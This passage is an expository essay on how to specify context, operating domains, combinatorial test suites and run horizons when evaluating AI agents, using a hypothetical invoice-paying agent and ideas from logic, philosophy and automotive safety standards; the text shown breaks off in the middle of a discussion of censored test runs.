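# Specifying context for evaluating AI agents in open-ended environments

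## What counts as context, and why it cannot be listed in full

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to what happens. Its environment is everything those tools can reach and everything that can change while the agent works, such as files, databases, web services and the people it emails. A task gives the agent a goal in that environment, usually as a short written instruction. Before they trust an agent with real work, developers and outside testers run it through an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks that each have an environment and a scoring method.

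An instruction rarely determines the right action by itself. The right action also depends on context, which is everything outside the literal instruction that bears on what the agent should do, including facts, rules, history, people and their purposes. If a test leaves out an important piece of context, it may pass an agent that will later do damage, or fail one that acted sensibly. People who build evaluation suites therefore need to know how much context can be written down in advance. Logicians and philosophers have long studied the same question, with rather discouraging results.

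### An agent with invoices to pay

Imagine a company that has put an agent in charge of its supplier invoices. The agent can read a shared mailbox, look up suppliers and purchase orders in the accounting system, write to colleagues, and send payments from the company's bank account. On Wednesday morning the finance manager sends it one line: "pay what is due by Friday".

The line is already ambiguous. It may mean that the payments should go out by Friday, or that the agent should pay every bill whose due date falls on or before Friday, and the manager has probably never noticed the difference. But even with that cleared up, what the agent ought to do depends on context of at least five kinds:

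- The state of the environment. Forty invoices sit in the mailbox, two of them copies of the same bill, and the account holds enough money for about thirty. Friday is a bank holiday, so a payment has to leave on Thursday to arrive in time.
- Organisational rules. Any payment above €10,000 needs a second approval, and nobody may change a supplier's bank details without phoning the supplier first.
- History. In March the company refused to pay one supplier for a broken pump, and the dispute is still open. The supplier has since sent the same bill again under a new number.
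- The wishes of the people involved. The finance manager wants to keep enough cash for Monday's wages. A two-person workshop that makes spare parts has asked, politely, for its money early.
- General norms. Any decent bookkeeper would know not to show one supplier another's prices, and not to cover up a mistake by editing the ledger.

An evaluator would look for these in different places. The accounting system holds most of the state, and the staff handbook holds some of the rules. The history is in old emails and people's memories. People reveal their wishes when asked, and sometimes form them only then. Hardly anyone writes down general norms, because everyone in the office already knows them. The kinds also overlap. If the second approver is on holiday, that is a fact about the state of the environment, and it changes what a rule requires. Sorting context this way therefore helps an evaluator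 check for gaps, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the five lists is finite.

There is some reason to think that none of them has. The computational linguist Graeme Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, compared "context" with "stressor", the psychologists' word for anything that causes stress. A traffic jam is a stressor only for drivers who mind it, so one can't tell whether it is a stressor without seeing whether somebody gets stressed. Hirst held that context is the same sort of concept. Almost anything can be part of it, and only the effect in a particular case shows whether it is. For example, the typeface of an invoice has no bearing on the agent's task until a forged invoice arrives in the wrong typeface.

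### Three problems from logic

AI researchers met this difficulty early because they tried to write everything down. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, described what they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the task of stating what actions change without also having to list all the obvious things they don't change.

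A small example shows why context is hard to list in full. Under one rule, an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour. Under another, an object is in a given place after someone moves it there. Someone paints a red object blue in the house, then carries it to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that carrying an object changes its colour. Excluding it takes a third rule, known as a frame axiom. Another is needed to establish that painting an object doesn't move it, and so on, until M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms. An accounting system with 40 kinds of action and 500 recorded properties would need close to 20,000, most of them as obvious as "paying the electrician does not change the plumber's address".

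The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but no rule about moving cups covers spoons. Similarly, when the invoice agent pays a large bill on Wednesday, the balance drops. This may leave too little money for Monday's wages, which may lead to an overdraft fee. A description of the action "pay invoice" includes none of these effects.

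The qualification problem concerns the conditions that must hold for an action to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another. Likewise, a payment goes through only if the account number is right, the money is there, the bank's system is running, the supplier still exists, and no court has frozen the supplier's account. This list could also be extended indefinitely.

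### What defaults settle, and what they leave open

People cross rivers without going through such lists. They assume that the boat will do unless something is wrong with it, and McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, turns that habit into a formal step. Let A be the facts taken into account, written as one sentence that uses a predicate P. Let A(Φ) be the same sentence with some other predicate Φ in place of P. To circumscribe P in A is to accept, for every Φ that one can write,

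[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

If Φ fits the facts and P covers everything Φ covers, then P and Φ cover the same things. P therefore covers only what the facts require it to cover.

In the invoice example, let P be "prevents this payment", and suppose the agent has two facts: a missing purchase order prevents the payment, and so does a wrong account number. Let Φ be the predicate that is true of nothing, so it covers nothing outside P. Φ fits the facts only if the purchase order exists and the account number is right, because otherwise something would have to fall under Φ. The agent checks both, finds them in order, and may conclude that nothing prevents the payment, without having to rule out other problems such as a fire at the bank. If it then learns that a court has frozen the supplier's account, and that frozen accounts prevent payments, it can no longer draw that conclusion.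 Unlike ordinary logic, this method lets a new premise remove a conclusion, which a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions requires.

The same trick works for the frame problem, with the default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, but it needed a good deal of repair. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires. A naive default that minimizes changes equally allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Later formalisms handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. McCarthy (1985) already thought it was essentially solved and wanted a different name for the wider problem that philosophers had begun to discuss.

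That wider problem is about relevance, and defaults do not address it. McCarthy acknowledged that concluding the boat is usable is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that a program would need separate rules of thumb for deciding what to circumscribe and when to take it back. Circumscription determines what a reasoner should conclude from a collection of facts, but not whether that collection includes the court order about the frozen account.

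McCarthy's best illustration is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking half a mile upstream to use the bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. Shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. His responses break the convention that nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the statement and common sense supply. McCarthy described circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in life, where someone asked to help six people cross a river would look for a bridge.

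A test environment written by one person contains only what that person put there, so an agent that treats "I know of no obstacle" as "there is no obstacle" will nearly always be right. In the invented company, the same agent would sooner or later send money to a frozen account. A suite of puzzles cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the bridge from one that never would.

Assigning probabilities does not easily solve the problem either, because a possibility must be on the list of outcomes before it can have a probability, and the list is incomplete. McCarthy answered the suggestion that one could simply call the bridge improbable by saying that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider bridges and sea monsters at all.

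Which facts are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot; if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is bare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no limit in advance to what might matter, just as in science evidence from a remote field can overturn a theory. He called the problem of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". McDermott replied that people overlook things too, and that we can hardly demand more of a machine. That is fair, but it leaves open where a sensible reasoner should stop. An invoice agent faces the frame problem as the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) defined it in *Cognition in Context*, without reference to logic: the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond well to relevance that shifts with context.

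### Two meanings of "horizon"

"Horizon" has two easily confused uses here. Engineers use it for a length of time. The run horizon is the time over which a run continues and the evaluator counts its consequences. For the invoice agent, it might end on Friday evening, or a month later, when the workshop has either been paid or started looking for another customer.

The philosopher Edmund Husserl used "horizon" differently, to mean the open range of ways the present situation could unfold without surprise, which grows out of everything a person has lived through. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, explain this with an oak tree seen from the front. The viewer expects the tree to have a back, with more or fewer branches and bark of roughly the same colour. These expectations are open but not arbitrary, because a sign nailed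 to the far side or a coat of spray paint would surprise the viewer. Such a surprise changes the viewer's background knowledge, so that paint on the back of an oak is no longer unthinkable.

A bookkeeper who opens an invoice from a familiar supplier has a horizon of this kind. She expects an amount in the usual range and a line or two of description, and she would stop at a foreign bank account even if she had never formed a rule about them. A longer run draws on more of this background, since more can happen in a month than in an afternoon, but even a two-minute task can depend on it entirely.

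### Can anyone make the background explicit?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and became the best-known critic of early AI, thought that context could not be listed in full. He drew mainly on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and wrote about the open background throughout his work, though he seldom used the word "horizon". Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, believed a few million stored facts would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus replied that the harder problem was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. Minsky then suggested "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with a list of normally relevant facts. But a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the list. That requires another frame, which the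 program must also recognise when to use, and the regress has no natural end. Dreyfus noted that Husserl had proposed much the same structure decades earlier. For a while, researchers avoided the problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which the designer had fixed in advance the few features that could matter, but their successes there did not carry over to the real world.

Dreyfus's older book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) contains the part of the argument that should worry an evaluator most. Dreyfus wrote that what people do in context is regular, but that rules do not cover it completely and need not. In an example he borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, traffic regulations permit some movements and forbid others, but do not try to guide every step a pedestrian takes. A town that tightens one of them gets no closer to an ideal code that would guide every step, because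 nobody has any idea what such a code would be. Likewise, adding a paragraph on bank holidays to a company handbook brings it no nearer to being complete. Dreyfus added that human concerns are only as specific as the situation requires. If someone asked the finance manager whether "due" includes the workshop's polite request, he might have to think about it. Until he had, he would have no wish on the matter for a test author to record.

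Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith used mathematics to reach a similar conclusion in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that human dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so no training set could be large enough, and that what speakers leave implicit cannot be fully derived from what they make explicit. They concluded that no machine would hold convincing open-ended conversations. Language models now do so every day, so at least one premise was wrong or much weaker than it looked. A narrower point still holds, which is that recordings contain only what people made explicit. For example, an archive of the company's paid invoices shows that the March bill went unpaid but may contain nothing about the pump. Landgrebe and Smith also exempted highly restricted settings from their argument, and stating the range of situations a suite covers is an attempt to work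 within one.

Researchers disagree about how modern systems affect Dreyfus's argument. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that history proved him partly wrong about the engineering. Attention, the operation by which a language model weighs every part of its input against every other part, appears to pick out what is relevant without a regress of rules. Shakeri still objects that the machine calculates relevance but does not care about anything. On this view, it can put 60% on one reading and 40% on another, but nothing in it would make it question whether it should be optimising at all. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, holds that the frame problem still troubles current theories that treat the mind as a prediction machine. Shakeri's concession matters more to an evaluator than the objection does, because a behavioural test can show quite well whether the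 invoice agent stops and asks before it spends the money set aside for Monday's wages, but cannot settle whether the agent cares about the workshop.

McCarthy and Dreyfus both thought a complete list impossible. McCarthy took this as a reason to build reasoners that assume the normal case and retract that assumption when new information contradicts it, while Dreyfus took it as a sign that the whole programme of explicit representation was misguided. Hirst objected to the order of work. McCarthy and Saša Buvač had declined to define context and had gone straight to a formal logic of it. Hirst accepted this inside a formal system, for instance among databases built on different but fixed assumptions about the price of aeroplane parts. But he argued that formalisation should come near the end of an inquiry, and that in ordinary language speaker and hearer create contexts as they go. Ross Perot,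 in a presidential campaign, warned of the "giant sucking sound" of jobs leaving for Mexico. Three years later Jesse Jackson used the phrase in an article that had until then mentioned neither Perot nor the trade agreement, and both immediately became part of the context. If the finance manager had written "and no repeat of the pump business, please", he would have added the March dispute to the context in the same way.

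In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Philip Agre and Ian Horswill argue that people manage largely because the places they live and work in make it easy. They use "lifeworld" for an environment described through the customary activities that go on in it, and they catalogue structures that save its inhabitants from having to think. Shoppers don't memorise where each shop keeps its butter, because it is always in the dairy section. Hospital staff cannot see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so they treat the ones in paper wrappers as clean and the ones in the bin as dirty. Several of these structures could also be found in an accounts department. Paperwork follows a fixed path, so an invoice's location shows what has to happen to it next. Under the division of labour, the warehouse confirms the delivery, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to wonder about it. Where a step is more or less irreversible,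 such as a bank transfer, a well-ordered workplace makes it plain what has to come before it.

This is the most useful of the five positions for test design. It suggests that much of the context an agent needs is already in the workplace, in folders, stamps and routines, and that an evaluator can copy those without first writing a theory of relevance. An evaluator who removes them for simplicity tests the agent in a stranger and harder place than the one where it will work. Dreyfus objected to an earlier program of Agre's, which steered a character through a video game about penguins and blocks of ice. He said the program sidestepped the frame problem rather than solving it, because the programmers had decided beforehand everything that could matter in the game. His objection partly applies to the accounts department as well. Customs guide people through ordinary days, but a fraudster who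 knows them will make sure the forged invoice ends up in the "approved" folder.

### Coping with context and sampling it

These writers were asking how a mind or a machine can act well in an open world. An evaluator has a smaller job. The agent must handle whatever arrives in the mailbox, where nothing marks which facts matter. The evaluator needs a set of cases that resembles what will arrive, in roughly the right proportions, and a defensible view of what the agent should have done in each case.

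Evaluators have an easier task than the agent in several ways. An evaluator who plants a frozen account in a test knows before the run that this detail matters. The evaluator can also spend a week on a single invoice, consult the finance manager, and read the agent's logs afterwards, while the agent has to decide at the payment screen. And a sample supports conclusions about things that nobody has listed. An inspector who opens two hundred tins of fish learns roughly what share of the batch is bad without a list of all the ways fish can spoil. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* makes the related point that a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world. That makes frames inadequate for a robot meant to respond to every situation, since there is no "frame of all frames", but valuable for evaluating complex systems.

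But the tins came from one batch and were drawn at random. With context, someone first has to define the batch, which is the agent's operating domain, and then find cases. If the author invents them, they will contain only the obstacles that occurred to the author, who relies on defaults like everybody else and is no more likely than the puzzle-solver to think of the bridge. Real cases are better, and there are ways to estimate how much a sample of them misses, but a case taken from the files tends to lose its background. Without the emails about the pump, for example, the right thing to do with the March invoice is to pay it.

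The same problem arises in grading. Suppose the answer key marks a payment as due, but the agent withholds it because the supplier's letterhead shows a new address and the last two deliveries were short. The author had thought of neither fact, so someone has to decide without the answer key whether they were relevant.

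## Stating the claim and the range of situations it covers

An evaluator has to define the operating domain and what counts as success within it. It is best to write both down before testing, because a claim written afterwards tends to describe whatever the tests happened to measure.

A usable claim about the invented invoice agent might read as follows. This version of the agent can read the mailbox and the accounting system, and may send payments of up to €50,000. It correctly handles at least 98 of every 100 invoices from domestic suppliers in a week when the bank's systems are running and someone in the finance office answers messages within two hours. Handling an invoice correctly means paying it if the finance manager, knowing all the facts, would have paid it, and otherwise stopping to ask him.

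The wording is clumsy, but every phrase narrows the claim. If the company changes the underlying model, raises the payment limit or adds foreign suppliers, it is making a different claim and needs new evidence. The broader claim that "the agent can handle accounts payable" rules out so little that it is hard to think of a test result that would refute it.

### From a worry to a construct

A finance manager would ask whether the agent is going to do something stupid with the company's money. To test for that, the evaluator has to define the construct, meaning the ability or tendency the test is supposed to measure, precisely enough that two people reading the same log would usually agree on whether the agent showed it. Test builders often skip this step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or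 none.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for turning a worry into a construct. A team first collects what the organisation already has, such as process maps, policies, logs and a list of the people affected. It interviews those people, groups their concerns, and names and defines each group. Then it works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people fear, and what an observer would see along the way. The team records the results, and what it still doesn't know, in a "Context Brief".

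In the paper's example, a rail operator wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Someone at the company asks whether staff are relying too much on the tool and losing critical skills, and the team categorizes this concern as "over-reliance". This would likely happen because recruiters under time pressure trust the tool's top-ranked applicant. An observer could therefore count how often recruiters override the ranking and note whether they read the tool's summary before the application itself, neither of which a test of the model alone would reveal.

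The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work, so the case for the procedure rests on argument so far. Still, they seem right that a language model can summarise the policies and logs, but an evaluator usually has to talk to people to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure. In the invoice company, an evaluator would learn about the pump from those conversations.

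The finance manager's worry would probably split into several constructs. One might be "warranted stopping", in which the agent holds a payment and asks a named person about it when a fact it can access raises doubt that the company owes the money, that the account belongs to the supplier, or that the agent may pay without approval. The evaluator could then check whether the money left the company's account, whom the agent wrote to, and whether its message mentioned the fact that raised the doubt.

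A good definition also distinguishes the construct from similar ones, which is a criterion in the scoring rubric of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). An agent may hold a suspicious payment because it is prudent, because it can't use the payment form, or because it holds every payment. A paired case can help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator removes only the suspicious fact from the invoice and checks whether the agent now pays.

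A definition can be so loose that its scope is unclear, or so rigid that it excludes cases that belong. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to limit both problems by writing a concept as a set of sentence templates with slots. For hate-based rhetoric, one template describes text that mentions a target group and expresses hate towards it. One slot lists the kinds of group and another lists the kinds of expression, from slurs to dehumanising comparisons, each with its own definition.

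In one study, researchers had a language model write specifications for two concepts, and translated published research on the same concepts into the same format by hand. One expert per concept then scored the results from 1 to 5. For hate-based rhetoric, every version got 1 for clarity, including the handmade one. For digital empathy, a version the model wrote from a single prompt got 4 and the handmade one got 2. Two experts, both co-authors, cannot settle which method is better, but the low scores suggest that a definition can follow the format and still be unclear.

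The format is still useful for testing agents, because the slots show what to vary. In the invoice example, the template could be "the agent releases a payment although a disqualifying fact was visible in some place". The disqualifying fact might be a duplicate, an open dispute or an unconfirmed change of bank details, and the place might be the invoice, the accounting system or an old email.

### What road-vehicle engineers do

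The rest of the claim concerns the range of situations it covers. Engineers who build automated vehicles have long specified this range, which they call the operational design domain. The term comes from SAE J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering association SAE. ISO (2022), the international standards body, adopted it in ISO 21448 as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These can include place, time, weather and aspects of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. ISO 34503, from 2023, provides a taxonomy for describing them. Under SAE's scheme, only level 5, full automation, has an unlimited domain. A vendor who offers an agent for "any office task" is in effect claiming an unlimited domain as well.

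Engineers often describe a driving scene in layers. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists six: the road network and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. The list helps people consider more than cars and rain. Most of the layers have counterparts in an office. For example, approval rules correspond to the road network, and an approver's two-week leave is a temporary change, like roadworks.

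ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a particular condition exposes a weakness in the design. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. An agent that pays a convincing forged invoice fails in much the same way, so this standard is a closer model for agent testing than older standards on faulty electronics.

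The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. With invoices, the four areas look like this:

- Known and not hazardous: an ordinary bill that matches its purchase order.
- Known and hazardous: a bill with new bank details that nobody has confirmed. The evaluator can write tests for this directly.
- Unknown and hazardous: a situation that would trip the agent up and that nobody on the team has thought of. Examples are available only in hindsight.
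- Unknown and not hazardous: an oddity that nobody foresaw and that the agent takes in its stride.

*Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car-industry standards body ASAM, describes the aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and providing evidence that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown, unsafe one. More hand-written tests help with the first part. The second requires an estimate of the unseen share, which is the chance that the next real case is of a kind absent from the sample.

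### Domains for language-model agents

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that AI systems in general need a stated domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm, and aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Yet most AI audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will operate. Khlaaf wrote that a general-purpose model has too many applications to assess together, and proposed a separate risk assessment for each application, covering the people involved, the interfaces, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

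*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to defining a domain for language-model agents. Its domain has five dimensions: physical conditions, what the sensors can perceive, circumstances such as time of day and access restrictions, authorisation and policy, and social norms such as privacy. The paper adds the last two to the road-vehicle scheme. Within the domain, a second specification sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

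In their example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. A clinical procedure is under way in room 15, so the robot must skip it. The corridor to room 12 is dim but still within the domain, provided the robot moves slowly. The invoice agent could have similar gradations. It might pay invoices below €10,000 on its own, but prepare payments above that and wait for the second approver. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a business document of this kind, an authorisation profile that ties an agent's permissions to stated conditions and to technical controls that enforce them.

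Much of the vehicle method also works for office agents: tying a score to conditions, counting the system's own settings among those conditions, and planning for what happens at the edge of the domain. But a sensor can measure rain, whereas whether a bill is "in dispute" depends on what people wrote to each other and what they meant. Bensalem and colleagues have their system first estimate the state of the world and then answer yes or no to whether that state is inside the domain. For an office agent, most of the difficulty is in the estimate. A user can also push an agent out of its domain with one sentence, such as a request to negotiate a discount, while a passenger can't give a car a different kind of task just by asking.

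The domain has to cover the states an agent can create as well as those it starts in. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp distinguishes context that the environment imposes from context that the agent causes, such as a robot's falling battery charge. Similarly, the invoice agent may start the week with enough cash but no longer have enough after making thirty payments.

### Twelve factors, four values each

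After writing down the domain, the evaluator can break it into factors and list the values each may take. The table below shows these factors and values for the invented company.

| Factor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | under €1,000 | €1,000 to €10,000 | just over €10,000 | over €40,000 |
| Due date | last week | Wednesday | Friday | in a month |
| Bank holidays this week | none | Thursday | Friday | Thursday and Friday |
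| Cash in the account | ample | enough, but not for Monday's wages too | enough for thirty of forty bills | none |
| Purchase order | matches | missing | lower amount | already used up |
| Delivery | complete | partial | damaged | none recorded |
| Copies | none | exact copy | same bill, new number | reminder for a paid bill |
| Supplier's bank details | unchanged | changed, confirmed by phone | changed, unconfirmed | first invoice from this supplier |
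| Second approver | in the office | away, deputy in | away, no deputy | has refused |
| Dispute | none | settled | open, in the accounting system | open, only in old emails |
| Supplier's message | none | polite request for early payment | threat to stop deliveries | offer of a discount |
| Format | PDF | scan | text of an email | photograph |

Testing every combination of twelve factors with four values each would take 4^12 = 16,777,216 runs, or about 32 years at one run a minute. Software testers usually require only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in at least one test. Twelve factors form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 1,056 value pairs. Each test sets all twelve factors and so covers 66 value pairs, which means that covering all of them takes at least 1,056 / 66 = 16 tests.

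Sixteen tests would cover every pair of values only if no pair occurred twice, which is possible for at most five factors with four values each. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the smallest possible suite as 19 tests for six factors and 21 for seven. A suite that works for twelve factors also works for any seven of them, so twelve factors need at least 21 tests.

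A simple construction shows that 32 tests are enough. The columns of the 16-test suite for five factors are numbered 1 to 5, and each of the twelve factors gets a different two-digit label made from those digits. In the first 16 tests, each factor copies the column given by its first digit, and in the next 16, the column given by its second. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so any two factors copy different columns in at least one half, and all their value pairs appear there. The exact minimum is therefore at least 21 and at most 32. The US standards agency NIST notes that such minimums are generally unknown, and publishes tables of good, ready-to-use suites.

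NIST's studies of real software failures make pairs a sensible target. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure, taken from medical device recall records, that occurred when the altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who varied one setting at a time could miss it. In a NASA database application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Across six studies, NIST found no failure that needed more than four to six factors, although one of the six used errors that researchers had planted. In a 2016 bulletin, NIST still knew of none that involved more than six. Covering every three-way combination in the invoice table would take at least 4^3 = 64 tests, and every six-way combination at least 4^6 = 4,096.

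These figures come from conventional programs, where the same input generally produces the same failure. It is an open question how well they carry over to agents, which may fail on one run of a test and succeed on the next. If a certain pair of values makes an agent fail 10% of the time, the evaluator needs 22 runs of a test containing that pair to have a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Running all 32 tests 22 times each takes 704 runs.

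One problem in a test can also hide another. If a test includes both a missing purchase order and unconfirmed bank details, a careful agent stops at the first problem, and the evaluator doesn't learn how it would have handled the second. Some combinations are impossible, since a supplier who has never sent an invoice before can hardly have a settled dispute. The evaluator has to remove those and rearrange the remaining tests.

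A score on such a suite also doesn't estimate how often the agent will succeed at work. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if nine-tenths of the test pictures are cats, 86% if nine-tenths are dogs, and 90.7% if cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany. Eight of the 32 tests in the invoice suite have unconfirmed bank details, but in a real mailbox only one invoice in five hundred might have them. To get a realistic success rate, the evaluator has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs, or sample real cases.

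The most serious limit is that the arithmetic applies only to the factors in the table. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the share of untested combinations to measure the remaining risk, which is reasonable for the listed factors. But the invoice table has no row for court orders, so a suite could cover every pair, or all 16,777,216 combinations, without including a frozen account. Adding that row would fix this gap, but the qualification problem means that the table will always leave out some other relevant factor.

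### Cases outside the domain

The mailbox will eventually contain something the claim does not cover, such as a bill from a foreign supplier, and the domain statement should specify what the agent does then. Road-vehicle engineers plan a fallback for such cases, in which either a person takes over the driving or the vehicle brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping somewhere safe. The fallback has to suit the task. An invoice agent that only stops may leave the company with a late fee, so it might instead hold the payment, leave the ledger unchanged, and write to the finance manager well before the bank's Thursday deadline.

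The agent should refuse when nobody has authorised it to do what it has been asked, such as paying €80,000. It should hand over when the payment is legitimate but needs a person's judgement. A handover works only if somebody is there to receive it. In ISO's vocabulary, this person is a "fallback-ready user" and must be able to step in within a suitable time. The invoice claim depends on an answer within two hours, so a week when the whole finance office is at a conference is outside the domain. Whether it refuses or hands over, the agent should record what it saw and did.

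Noticing that a case falls outside the domain is harder. Ordinary software can check simple limits, such as the supplier's country or the size of the payment, without relying on the agent's judgement. For less obvious limits, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from operating data and then using it to monitor the system. Experts have traditionally written the domain by hand early in development. Monitoring against a domain derived from data can catch odd combinations that nobody wrote down, such as a supplier who normally bills monthly and has now billed three times in a week.

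But an unusual case is not necessarily outside the domain, and Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about detectors that compare a model's inputs with its training data. A photographed invoice in an odd typeface may be within the claim, while a bill from a supplier with a frozen account can look normal and still fall outside it. The agent may detect some cases outside the domain itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes work it ask or abstain when unsure. The company has to check afterwards for cases that both the software and the agent miss, by following up suppliers' complaints and having a person review a random sample of completed payments.

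An evaluator should test this behaviour too, and score it separately from ordinary work. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 invoices are outside the domain. The agent hands over 18 of them, but also hands over 49 (5%) of the other 980, so nearly three out of four of its 67 handovers are unnecessary. A finance manager who notices this may start approving them without reading.

The records then go back to whoever maintains the domain statement. If foreign bills keep arriving, the company can add them to the domain and test the agent on them, or route them to a person before the agent sees them. It should not decide after a bad payment that the invoice had been outside the domain, because any agent can reach 100% that way. Each version of the statement therefore needs a date, and a failure counts against the version in force when it happened.

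## Choosing when a run ends and which consequences count

The claim about the hypothetical invoice agent covers a week of work, but it does not specify when the evaluator stops checking the results. A payment to the wrong account may still look like a success on Friday evening because the supplier who should have been paid has not yet complained. Setting the run horizon therefore means deciding both how long the agent acts and how long afterwards its actions can still change its score.

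### Adding up the score of a run

Some tasks have a fixed end, such as getting this week's bills out before the bank closes on Thursday. The argument about the broken pump will end when one side gives way, but nobody knows when that will be. Looking after the company's invoices has no planned end, since new ones keep arriving.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has standard ways of scoring all of these. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the scores for successive steps. If the run ends after T steps, the evaluator can simply add them:

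r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Without a fixed end this sum may grow for ever, and then it no longer separates a good agent from a mediocre one. One remedy is to discount, which means multiplying each step's score by one more factor of g, a number between 0 and 1:

r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

The other remedy is the average reward, which is the total over the first T steps divided by T, as T becomes very large.

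Discounting can describe a task with an unknown end as well as impatience. Suppose that after every step the run stops with probability 1 − g, whatever the agent has done. The first step always happens, and step n happens with probability gⁿ⁻¹, because the run must continue after each of the n − 1 steps before it. If rₙ is the reward at step n, the expected value of the undiscounted sum is r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …, which is the discounted total.

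With g = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps on average. A test that stops after 300 steps leaves out 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the total weight. If every step scores between 0 and 1, an endless run can score at most 100, so the test's score is within 5 points of what the endless run would score.

That guarantee depends on the limits on each step's score. An agent with access to a bank account can lose more in one late step than it earned in the previous thousand, so the steps that carry only 5% of the weight may do most of the damage. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a step. If the invoice agent takes 60 actions a day, 300 steps last one working week when each action is a step and more than a year when each working day is a step.

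A long-run average can hide a large early loss. An agent that sends €40,000 to a fraudster in its first week and never errs again has the same long-run average as one that never erred, because the loss's effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the run continues. The average is also hard to measure when some mistakes are impossible to recover from. If one bad payment can bankrupt the company, a single long run shows only one possible outcome, so the evaluator needs many runs.

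### Runs that stop before anything goes wrong

Most test runs end because the budget runs out, not because the agent has failed. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning we know only that the first failure would have come after the cut-off. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial closes while many patients are still alive, and survival analysis was developed to handle it.

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs of the invoice agent and watches each one for up to ten days to see when it first makes a wrong payment. One run fails on day 4. A server crash ends two others on day 5, before either has failed. Two more fail, on days 8 and 9, and the remaining five reach the end of day 10 without a wrong payment.

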